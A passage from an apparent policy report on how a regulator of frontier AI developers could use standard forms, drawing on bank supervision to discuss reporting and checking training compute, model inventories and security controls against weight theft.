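The two results are consistent. Once a rating was about six months old, new filings were the better guide for a regulator who could use only one of them. For at least another year, on average, using both was better than using the filings alone.

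### Examiners also correct the forms

More recent data also suggest that examinations and filings suit different time horizons. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023, covering about 10,000 banks, of which around 550 failed. Examiners' ratings tended to predict failure within a year better than measures from the call report did. A cut-off that wrongly flagged about 5% of the surviving banks caught close to 90% of the failing ones. At longer horizons, simple financial measures predicted failure better than the ratings. The short-term result somewhat overstates examiners' ability to predict failure, because regulators decide when to close a bank, and a rating of 5 partly reflects a decision they are about to make.

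Correia and colleagues also found that examiners change what banks report. Banks often revise their call reports after submitting them, and the chance of a revision jumps in the month of an examination and just after it. Banks within a year of failure that had been examined in the previous quarter had a 30% chance of revising their reported capital down and a 2% chance of revising it up. Revisions after examinations can explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years.

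To check whether banks would have made these corrections anyway, Correia and colleagues studied banks whose examinations alternate on a fixed schedule between federal examiners and generally more lenient state examiners. Corrections were more common after federal examinations, so the examiners must have caused at least some of them. In a revised summary of the study, they conclude that supervision itself produces part of the "hard information" regulators rely on when closing banks.

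The table above compares an examiner's rating with call reports that examiners had been correcting for years, so nobody knows how well the model would have done with unchecked filings.

In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) used 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 2005 and 2023 to estimate how much examiners add to the information already on file. A model using earlier ratings, financial data and market prices explained 70 to 80% of the variation in new ratings. Earlier ratings reflect what previous examiners learned, so the financial data alone would probably explain less.

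The remaining 20 to 30% partly reflected real information. Examiners departed from the model's prediction by 0.027 of a grade more when they visited in person than when they worked remotely, and nearly all of that difference came from privately held banks, about which the public knows least. Examiners based more than 50 miles away stayed 0.033 of a grade closer to the prediction. These effects are small, at 12% and 15% of the average departure. A departure can also be wrong, and some examiners are persistently tougher than others. Still, banks went on to have more bad loans when examiners had been more lenient than the model predicted.

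Examiners missed the problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which they had rated 2, or satisfactory, before it failed in March 2023. *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites an analysis showing that the bank was effectively insolvent by September 2022 and asks why supervisors did not use its call reports to see how much value its bonds had lost. These standard forms contained the evidence, but somebody had to recalculate the bank's capital at market prices to see it. Such misses are rare, since only 7% of failing banks in Correia and colleagues' data had a rating of 1 or 2 in their final year.

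### What carries over to frontier AI

Some of these lessons should hold in any industry. Quarterly forms stay more current than occasional examinations, examinations find things that companies don't volunteer, and their findings go out of date faster when a company is changing quickly. Nobody has measured how quickly findings about AI developers go out of date, but some probably do so much faster than others. An assessment of a model's hacking ability may be out of date as soon as the company trains a better model, while an account of who can overrule the safety team may hold for a year or more. A regulator could therefore examine models much more often than it examines management.

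The banking studies also give little support for relying on AI developers' forms without inspection. Filings beat old ratings in most of Cole and Gunther's tests, but call reports are useful partly because examiners make banks correct them. An AI regulator that collected figures for years without ever checking them against a developer's records would have a much weaker source than the one bank economists tested.

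Regulators of Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank already had most of the evidence they needed. At Davis-Besse, it was scattered among inspectors' reports, a laboratory result and a company file with photographs. An AI regulator might find it easier to bring such evidence together because it would oversee only a few companies. It could make one small team responsible for reading each developer's filings together with the inspectors' notes, including notes that had not led to a formal finding. It would also be worth copying the Oconee warning, so that when one developer discovers a serious flaw, officials could ask all the others the same specific question within days, without waiting for the next quarterly form.

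The statistical methods will not transfer to frontier AI, which has nothing like the record of failures they rely on. Cole and Gunther note that models like theirs typically need 50 to 100 failures to produce accurate forecasts, and they worried about using theirs in the 1990s because only 11 banks failed in 1994. Their model also produced many false alarms, since about 773 of the 988 banks it ranked in the worst 10% survived. A bank regulator can tolerate that because it uses the list only to choose which of thousands of banks to examine first, a choice an AI regulator doesn't face.

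Nuclear regulators have had fewer disasters to learn from, but they understand how reactors fail in enough detail to estimate how much a broken pump raises the chance of an accident. Nobody can yet make that calculation for a missed safety test at an AI company. The NRC left some thresholds blank when it had no risk data to support them, and an AI regulator that did the same would leave most blank at first. Its early thresholds could reasonably prompt a phone call or a visit, but a Red grade would imply more knowledge of the risk than anyone has.

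Banks and reactors also have settled measures. Accountants worked out what counts as a bank's capital over generations of argument, and a gallon of coolant is the same at every plant. AI developers have not agreed on what counts as a safety incident. A regulator should probably still set a few definitions early and keep the filings, even before it knows which values are dangerous. Cole and Gunther could test their seven figures only because thousands of banks had been reporting them in the same form before the failures began.

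## Can training compute be reported on a standard form?

Training compute is the obvious first field to define because an arithmetic operation is the same at every company, a large training run leaves records in several places, and the answer is a single number. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers report the compute of both current and upcoming training runs. It would restrict this information to governments and keep it from rival developers because it is commercially sensitive.

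Companies can count training compute precisely enough to report it on a standard form. They will disagree more about which operations to include, and the total has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

### Two ways to count

The hardware method starts from the machines:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can do per second. Utilization is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and sometimes break down.

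Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 35% utilization, the total is about 3.0 × 10^26 operations. An error of five percentage points in utilization would change the total by about 14%, to 2.6 × 10^26 at 30% or 3.5 × 10^26 at 40%.

The architecture method starts from the model. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation is:

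operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. This formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it needs only those two numbers, both of which the developer knows exactly.

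Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 for anyone to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, matching Meta's reported total. Meta also reported using 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so their utilization was about 34%.

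Regulators can use this calculation to check a company's report. If the form asks for chip-hours, parameters and tokens as well as total compute, they can work out the implied utilization. A figure near 35% would be normal. At 90%, the company has probably left out some chips, and at 5% it may have included chips used for other work.

Competent people could still miscalculate the training compute of a model like V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the 37 billion active parameters, but 6.0 × 10^25 with all 671 billion, which is 18 times too high.

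The hardware method can also give a misleading total, because the result depends on which peak speed is used. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and Nvidia quotes about twice the peak speed for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work. Its pre-training (the main run, before any specialized training) took 2.66 million chip-hours. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations at 35% of the 16-bit peak, which matches the other method, but 6.6 × 10^24 at 35% of the 8-bit peak. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts "integer or floating-point operations" and does not specify their precision. One line of instructions on the form could specify it, and another could tell companies to count only active parameters.

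### Which operations count as training?

Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and then 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. If both count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold that American legislators have chosen. If only pre-training counts, the model stays below it.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts both, along with any "other substantial modification" by the developer, and California's law does much the same. That puts the example over the threshold, but developers could still count the operations in reinforcement learning differently. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Suppose the attempts used 3 × 10^25 of the operations and the adjustments used 1 × 10^25. A company that counted only the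 adjustments as training would report 8 × 10^25. The bill's wording most naturally covers both the attempts and the adjustments, but a form should say so.

"Substantial modification" is harder. Elsewhere the bill defines it as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. Some such changes use no training compute. The definition also applies only to frontier models, but a developer needs the compute count to find out whether its model is one. The drafters may have meant something looser here. The bill would give regulators 180 days to write criteria for the term and would let them set the format of companies' reports, so they could fix the problem without new legislation. Congress may also change the wording first. On 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, Representative Trahan released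 a section-by-section summary of her updated bill and said the full text would follow.

The European Union uses a broader definition. The preamble to its AI Act counts computation used for any activity meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The American bill does not mention synthetic data, although the word "includes" leaves room for it. A developer could therefore correctly report different totals for the same model in the EU and the United States.

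The difference can be large when a developer uses distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Suppose the teacher has 200 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. It then generates 50 trillion tokens of worked answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer keeps the best tenth. The student has 50 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, including the answers kept.

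| What the form counts | Student's reported compute |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 0.6 × 10^25 |
| Also generating the answers that the developer kept | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| Also generating the answers that it threw away | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Also training the teacher | 6.2 × 10^25 |

These totals for the same student differ by a factor of ten. The European wording clearly covers the second row and arguably the third. Discarded answers should probably count, since picking the best of ten attempts improves the data. The fourth row is more doubtful. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know how much compute went into it. A teacher with five students would also have its training counted five times.

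Merged models raise the same difficulty. A developer can average the parameters of two finished models into one, and the new model's own compute is then close to zero. Adding the totals of the two originals seems more sensible, unless both came from the same pre-training run, which the sum would count twice.

A form could avoid most of these arguments by having companies report the compute used for pre-training, reinforcement learning (attempts included) and synthetic data on separate lines. Companies would also name any models from which the new one was distilled or merged. Officials could then add up the lines as they liked and recalculate old totals if the law changed, which they could not do from a single total.

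### How could officials check the figure?

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let companies choose how to estimate training compute, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That tolerance is reasonable for a company using its own logs, though it could usually get a more accurate estimate with the architecture method.

Outsiders have much less information. The research group Epoch AI estimates the compute behind hundreds of models from published details, known chip clusters and comparisons with similar models. It treats even its more confident estimates as accurate only to within a factor of about three. A company that reported 3 × 10^26 when Epoch's estimate was 5 × 10^26 would not need to explain the difference, but if the estimate was 5 × 10^27, the company should be asked about it.

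Officials can do better than Epoch if they have the power to demand records from the companies that supply a developer. The best record is a cloud provider's bill. The 100-day run in the example above used 240 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be $480 million, and a company would be unlikely to lose a record of it. But developers that own their chips have no such bill.

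For those companies, officials could start with chip purchases, which set an upper limit on computing. A company with 100,000 chips of this kind can do at most about 1.1 × 10^27 operations a year at 35% utilization, enough for three and a half runs like the one in the example. A company that reports more must have used chips from elsewhere. Sales records show who bought the chips, but the buyer may not be the user. In early December 2026, Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he said he had been unaware of any diversion, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have counted every chip shipped there.

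Electricity use is harder to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that once servers, networking and cooling are added. A hundred thousand of them would need about 140 megawatts, a load the local utility would know about, and would use about 340 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. If metered use is only a third of that, the run did not happen as reported.

Officials can also use the size of a computing site as an indicator. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, asked for reports on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At 35% utilization, such a cluster would take about 33 days to reach 10^26 operations, so a list of large clusters roughly shows where a frontier model could be trained. The list becomes less useful as developers learn to spread one training run over several sites.

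These records measure how heavily the chips were used, but not what they were used for. The same chips may serve customers in the morning and train a model at night, and most large developers run many experiments that never become products. To tie chip-hours to a particular model, officials need the developer's job logs, which list what ran on which machines and when. An inspector could pick one model a year and trace its reported total through those logs to the bills or the power meter. This would take some days of skilled work, but it is close to ordinary auditing and requires little judgement about AI.

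Even with these checks, a company could probably understate its compute by 20 or 30% without anyone noticing. Hiding nine-tenths of a large run would be much harder, because the company would have to account for the missing chip-hours in several sets of records, some of them held by other firms. The disputes over definitions in the previous part are therefore the bigger worry, since a dishonest company could lower its reported figure much more by arguing about what to count.

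### Does more compute still mean more danger?

Over the past decade the compute used to train the largest models grew about four- or fivefold a year, by Epoch's estimates, and the models improved a great deal. Researchers have found that a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters together. But average error doesn't predict at what point a model will be able to help with a nerve agent, and there is much less evidence linking compute to dangerous skills than to general ones.

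The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given score on language benchmarks had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If the trend held, a skill that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 2 × 10^25 in 18 months and 4 × 10^24 in three years. Even at the slow end of the range, the 18-month figure would be about 4 × 10^25. The estimate comes from data up to 2023 and from ordinary benchmarks, so the exact rate is unreliable, but the direction is not in much doubt. A reported total therefore has to be interpreted according to its date, since 5 × 10^25 operations can probably produce a more capable model now than in 2024.

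Reinforcement learning has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, on top of V3. DeepSeek later reported that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3. With roughly 5% more compute, the score on a 2024 competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 39% to 80%. A form that recorded only total compute would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

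Larger developers produced the same kind of result. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was clearly more capable. OpenAI seems to have achieved this by putting more of its effort into post-training. Epoch expected the trend toward larger runs to resume, so this may have been a pause. Still, an official who used training compute to rank the two models by capability would have put them in the wrong order.

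Some of a model's ability now depends on compute used at run time, which training totals leave out. Reasoning models can work on a problem for longer when the user pays for it. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 88% when it used about 172 times as much computation on them. Training compute was the same in both cases. The gain was small for the price, but the price of run-time compute keeps falling, and a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay it.

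Distillation is the most awkward case for a compute field. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, took an openly available model with 32 billion parameters and trained it further on just 1,000 worked answers, most of whose reasoning came from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations, or one four-millionth of 10^26. The resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. The experiment shows that a large change in what a model can do may take far too little compute to be visible in a compute total. It doesn't show that anyone can make a dangerous model in half an hour, because the base model already had most of the knowledge and the test covered mathematics, not weapons.

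Governments have already acknowledged that the same amount of training compute can warrant reporting for one model but not another. Kolt and colleagues note that the 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but at 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. A form that reports compute therefore also needs to describe the training data, and Kolt and colleagues list the two together.

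### Is a cheap first filter good enough?

Defenders of compute reporting can accept nearly all of these objections. They argue that compute is an easy way to decide which models to examine first, and that the examination, not the compute figure, measures the risk. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

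I think the defence mostly succeeds, though less because of filtering than because compute is the only one of the seven indicators that a company can report before the model exists. A developer that has booked 100,000 chips for 100 days knows roughly how many operations the training run will perform. If its last run used 3 × 10^25 operations and the next will use 3 × 10^26, officials have months to find testers with the right skills. Because this compares the company with its own past, changes in the industry's efficiency matter less.

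Training compute becomes a less useful filter each year. It still identifies the very largest runs, but officials already know who is doing those. They lack warning of models that become unusually capable on an ordinary amount of compute, and a low figure on the form is misleading if anyone takes it as reassurance. Using compute as a filter is defensible only as long as officials can open an inquiry because of a high figure and remain free to open one when the figure is low.

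The case for reporting training compute on a standard form would no longer hold if the government began to ration compute. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let federal officials place bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models", of which compute is the obvious one. Developers would then have a strong reason to move work out of whatever the form counted, for instance from pre-training to synthetic data, or from the student model to the teacher. This would be a clear case of Goodhart's law, since companies could do it without lying, and the rule might well push them toward the methods that make compute a poor guide to capability. A limit may still be worth having, but it would need a much broader count than a reporting form does, and inspectors to decide borderline cases.

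Training compute does very well on two of the five tests for a template field. It has a natural unit once the instructions settle precision and active parameters, and it leaves more records with outside parties than most facts about an AI company do. Its reliability is good for a simple run and poor for a distilled or merged one. A regulator could measure how poor by sending every developer the hypothetical student model described above and asking for its total compute. Compute is weakest on validity, and a better form won't fix that because the problem comes from how developers now build models. Companies have had little reason to distort the figure so far, mainly because not much has depended on it.

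## Can model inventories and security controls be reported on a standard form?

Every compute total belongs to a particular model, so officials who collect the totals also need a list of each company's models. They also need to know how well the company protects them, since a thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of that computing for almost nothing. The common way of sorting indicators puts both subjects on a standard form, with the inventory as a list and security as a set of tick boxes. The list is hard to standardize because companies don't agree on what counts as one model. The security boxes are easy to tick accurately, but a company that ticks all of them can still have its weights stolen.

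### How banks list their models

Banks use statistical models to price loans, spot fraud and estimate losses. In 2011 US regulators issued guidance that banks should list every model in use, under development or recently retired, and put one person or team in charge of the list for the whole bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted the guidance later, and FDIC (2024) reproduces it. For each model, a bank would record:

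- its purpose, how staff use it and any limits on that use
- its inputs, including any other models that feed it, and its outputs
- whether it works properly, when staff last updated it and any exceptions to the bank's policy
- who developed it and who validated it, meaning who checked independently that it works as intended
- the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the model to stay valid

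With such a list, a bank that finds a flaw in one model can look up which other models depend on that model. Under the same guidance, the bank's internal auditors should check that the list is accurate and complete.

The Federal Reserve, which helped write the guidance, struggled to follow it. In 2019 it formed a committee to oversee the models it uses to supervise banks, including early-warning models of the kind that Cole and Gunther tested. Its inspector general examined the committee's work in *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022). The committee had two inventories, neither of which recorded whether the models worked properly, when they were last updated or when their next validation was due. One inventory left out a family of models and had not been updated since October 2020. Of the 11 models in use that the inspector general examined, only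 two had gone through both the committee's review and an independent validation, and seven had gone through neither.

The Federal Reserve had no obvious motive to hide its own models, and it knew which fields the guidance called for. But the committee's members were volunteers with other main jobs, and nobody was specifically responsible for the list. A form should therefore require AI developers to state who maintains the inventory and when that person last checked it against the company's systems.

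### What the 2026 revision changed

On 17 April 2026 the three US banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a looser text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It describes keeping an inventory as "common industry practice" and no longer lists what the inventory should contain, beyond enough information to understand the risks. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

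The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. It now covers only "complex" quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories, and excludes simple arithmetic and most rule-based software. The consultancy KPMG thinks this allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping", and Forvis Mazars' *Implications of the Updated Interagency MRM Guidance* (2026) suggests that smaller banks may drop some low-risk models from their lists. A bank's inventory could therefore shrink in 2026 even if the bank keeps using the same models. Banks asked Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, to narrow its definition, but OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect in May 2027, keeps the definition "intentionally broad" and includes AI.

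The American revision leaves out generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The best-established inventory practice in the United States therefore omits the kind of model that frontier developers build. The agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

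In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these systems, which it calls "super intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank's inventory may record who owns each system, where it came from, how much it does on its own and how staff monitor it. The framework sets no requirements for banks, and examiners are to use their judgement.

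OCC (2026) points out that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Under the April definition, the agent would usually not count as a model, so an inventory limited to complex systems can miss a dangerous one. An AI regulator should therefore decide what goes in the inventory partly by what a system can do.

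### What would a frontier developer enter?

A regulator could adapt most of the 2011 fields for AI developers. It would mainly need to add fields for which earlier model each one was built from and which safeguards each version has.

| Field | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| Identity | A permanent code, and the code of the model from which the company made this one |
| Owner | One named employee who answers for the model |
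| Purpose | What the model is for, and which uses the company forbids |
| Status | In training, in internal use, released, or retired but still in storage |
| Compute | Operations used, on separate lines for each kind of training |
| Safeguards | Which ones are active, and which the company has removed |
| Users | How many staff, customers and automated agents can run it |
| Testing | The date of the last test for dangerous capabilities, the exact version tested and who tested it |
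| Expiry | The date or event after which the test result no longer applies |

The expiry field matters more for AI than for banking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, so that the finding lapses automatically when those conditions change.

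Two people could agree on nearly everything in a row of this table and still disagree about how many rows it needs, because developers keep multiple versions of a model. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive points in training, to resume from after a crash. They fine-tune finished models for particular customers. They also keep versions without safeguards, because testers can't find out what weapons information a model can produce if safeguards block its answers.

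A hypothetical developer sells three models, and its staff use two more capable ones that it has not released. Its testers have a version of each public model with the safeguards removed, and four large customers each have a fine-tuned variant. That makes 12 versions that somebody can run. The company also stores 30 checkpoints from each of its five main training runs, 150 in all, and 38 experimental variants that its researchers have kept. If every stored set of weights counts as a model, the company has 200.

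An honest company could enter 3, 12 or 200 in a field labelled "number of models". The largest answer is about 67 times the smallest, compared with a tenfold range for the compute of a distilled model.

The most useful count depends on the danger. The count of three omits the two most capable models and all three versions without safeguards. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models that the companies had not released publicly. For theft, 200 is the right count, because a checkpoint from the last days of a training run is probably almost as good as the finished model. But officials who received 200 rows from each company would struggle to notice the few that mattered.

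### Who decides when a variant is a new model?

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should list a model variant separately if it needs its own validation, and cross-reference it to the others. This is sensible for a bank's own records, but as a reporting rule it would let a company decide which variants to report by deciding which ones need testing. The inventory would therefore be least complete at the companies that test least. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a model for a chemical company and decides that the change is too small to justify new tests, the variant would not be listed and officials would never learn of that decision.

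A regulator could avoid this by deciding itself what triggers a new row. A version might need its own row as soon as anyone outside the team that trained it can run it, the company removes a safeguard from it, or further training uses more than a set amount of compute. The invented developer would then report 12 rows, grouped under the five training runs. The other 188 sets of weights in storage would appear only as a total for each group.

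For models that a company updates continuously, the form also needs a rule for which earlier version each new one is compared with. Suppose a company retrains a model every week, each time using 0.5% as many operations as the original training, and the trigger for a new row is 5%. The company would never have to add a row if it compared each version with the previous week's, but would have to add one every ten weeks if it compared each version with the last one listed.

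British bank regulators faced the same problem with models that recalibrate themselves. The Bank of England's *PS6/23* (2023) combined the expectations for recalibration with those for other model changes. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) explains that banks have to assess the sum of small changes over a long enough period to tell whether intervention is needed.

A 5% trigger may be too high even if it applies to the sum of the changes, since DeepSeek needed only about 5% more compute to turn V3 into R1. A regulator could also require a new row every three months, however small the changes.

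### How could officials find a missing model?

Officials can't tell from an inventory alone which models a company has left off, but they can look for gaps by comparing it with the records they use to check compute. If a cloud provider billed a developer for 240 million chip-hours and the listed models account for 190 million, officials can ask what the other 50 million were for, though there may be an innocent explanation.

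More directly, an inspector could ask for logs of which sets of weights the company's servers loaded last month and match each one to a row. This would also catch models that used too little compute to leave a noticeable gap. The inspector would need access to the company's systems but little judgement about AI, and could do the check in a random month without warning. The logs would miss models that the company stores but never runs, so the inspector should also compare the stored totals with what is on the disks.

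### What do security certificates cover?

Security specialists have compiled long lists of controls, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights, and auditors check companies against these lists.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on how well a company protects the data it handles. The company describes its systems and controls, and the accountant assesses them against general criteria from the American accounting profession. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests records, typically covering three to twelve months, to see whether staff followed the controls.

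ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Auditors certify that a company has a system for finding its security risks and dealing with them. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the company states which of them apply to it and why. Two certified companies may therefore have quite different controls.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a much larger catalogue, with more than 1,000 controls and enhancements. Nobody applies all of them, so organizations use "overlays", which select and adapt the controls for one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for AI developers.

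Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, report that frontier developers typically disclose SOC 2 and ISO certifications on public "trust center" pages. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered companies' wider governance or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI also have certificates under ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, that cover model development as well as products. Bodkin and colleagues describe that standard as an audit of whether management processes exist.

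### Starting from the attacker

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND described five kinds of attacker in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They defined a company's security level by which of these attackers it could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources, up to roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
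| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

"Securing AI Model Weights" suggests controls for each security level (SL), but a company could have all the controls for SL3 and still fail to stop the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. The report also argues that no company could reach SL5 without years of work and help from national security agencies.

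Companies and governments have since adopted parts of this approach. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses the RAND levels to recommend how strongly to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must name the attackers that their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

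In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had applied its "ASL-3" security standard, with more than 100 controls, to Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. The number in ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's own scale, so officials shouldn't read it as SL3. A form that asked only for a "security level" would invite that confusion. Asking which attackers the company expected to stop would make the limits of the claim clear.

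### Does the control exist, does it run, and would it work?

A standard form is enough to report that a company has a rule requiring two people to approve any copying of model weights. The company has either adopted the rule or not, different people would give the same answer, and an official can ask for a copy of the policy.

To find out whether staff follow the rule, auditors can examine a sample of cases. If staff skip the second approval 5% of the time, an auditor who checks 60 random cases has about a 95% chance of finding at least one lapse (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). Gomez and colleagues think audits of systems like these cost less than audits of the models themselves, because ordinary IT auditing skills mostly transfer and the results stay current for longer.

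Sampling is good at finding sloppy habits but would probably miss a single theft. If a thief bypassed the rule once in 10,000 cases, the same sample of 60 would include that case only 0.6% of the time. Software can check all 10,000 log entries, but a careful thief may not leave one.

Auditors also depend on the company for the log. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance by how much auditors must take on trust. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice in AI and say the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

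Finding out whether the controls would stop an attacker requires a simulated attack. A company or regulator can hire a team to try to steal a dummy file the same size as the real weights, with an agreed budget, time limit and starting point. Officials learn more from a successful theft, which proves a weakness, than from a failed attempt.

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a company could keep out a criminal group. They hire a team that would break into a weak company 60% of the time and never into a strong one. If the team fails, the probability that the company is strong rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. The result would be little evidence that the company could keep out a state agency with a thousand staff and several years. It also goes out of date, partly because AI models are giving less skilled attackers better tools.

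The result of an attack test can still go on a form. Useful fields would be the date, who did the testing, what access they started with, how long they had, what they reached and whether the company has fixed the problem. Officials could then compare a company that had faced ten professionals for three months with one whose test lasted a week. They would also need to ask whether the company had chosen a weak team or a starting point that was easy to defend against.

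A few other measurements are also more informative than a ticked box. Anthropic's controls include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them out takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Security staff have that long to notice the theft, provided that they are monitoring the system and the thief has no other route. The limit has a clear unit and is directly related to the risk of theft, and an inspector can check it by sending out a dummy file. The number of people who can read the weights is nearly as useful a measure, if the company also counts administrators who could give themselves permission.

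### Where certified companies have failed

A recent incident shows why the three claims have to stay separate. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, which supplied its website analytics, and taken the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business users. OpenAI said its own systems were not breached. A form that covers only a developer's own controls will miss this kind of loss.

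In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, inside a software package. Anthropic attributed this to human error in packaging the release. The SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials it already held probably meant that many of its controls worked, but those controls did not prevent this mistake.

Certificates can give false comfort. Also in March 2026, attackers put malware that stole passwords and keys into LiteLLM, a smaller company's tool that many developers use to connect their programs to AI models. The company had advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification, obtained with the help of a start-up called Delve. An anonymous critic had accused Delve of producing sham evidence of compliance, which Delve denied. If the accusation was true, the certificates were unreliable evidence that the controls existed; otherwise, genuine controls had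 failed to stop the attack. Officials who saw only the word "certified" could not have told which, so a form should ask for the auditor's name and the full report.

These three incidents suggest that officials should closely examine suppliers and how software leaves the company, both of which a company can easily leave out of its audit. None of the incidents involved the theft of a frontier model's weights, and three cases can't show how often certified companies fail.

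### Would the filings help the thieves?

A detailed security filing could list which controls a company lacks, how far the last test team got and where the company stores its model weights, which would help an attacker decide where to start. A regulator that collected such filings from every developer would hold the reported weaknesses of all of them in one place.

Governments have failed to protect this kind of information before. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had removed the files but could not rule out that they had seen them. In early 2025 the OCC, a US bank regulator, discovered that hackers had been reading its officials' emails, some of which contained sensitive details about banks. Bloomberg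 reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then cut back on what they sent the OCC electronically. A breach can therefore expose the information a regulator holds and also lead companies to send it less.

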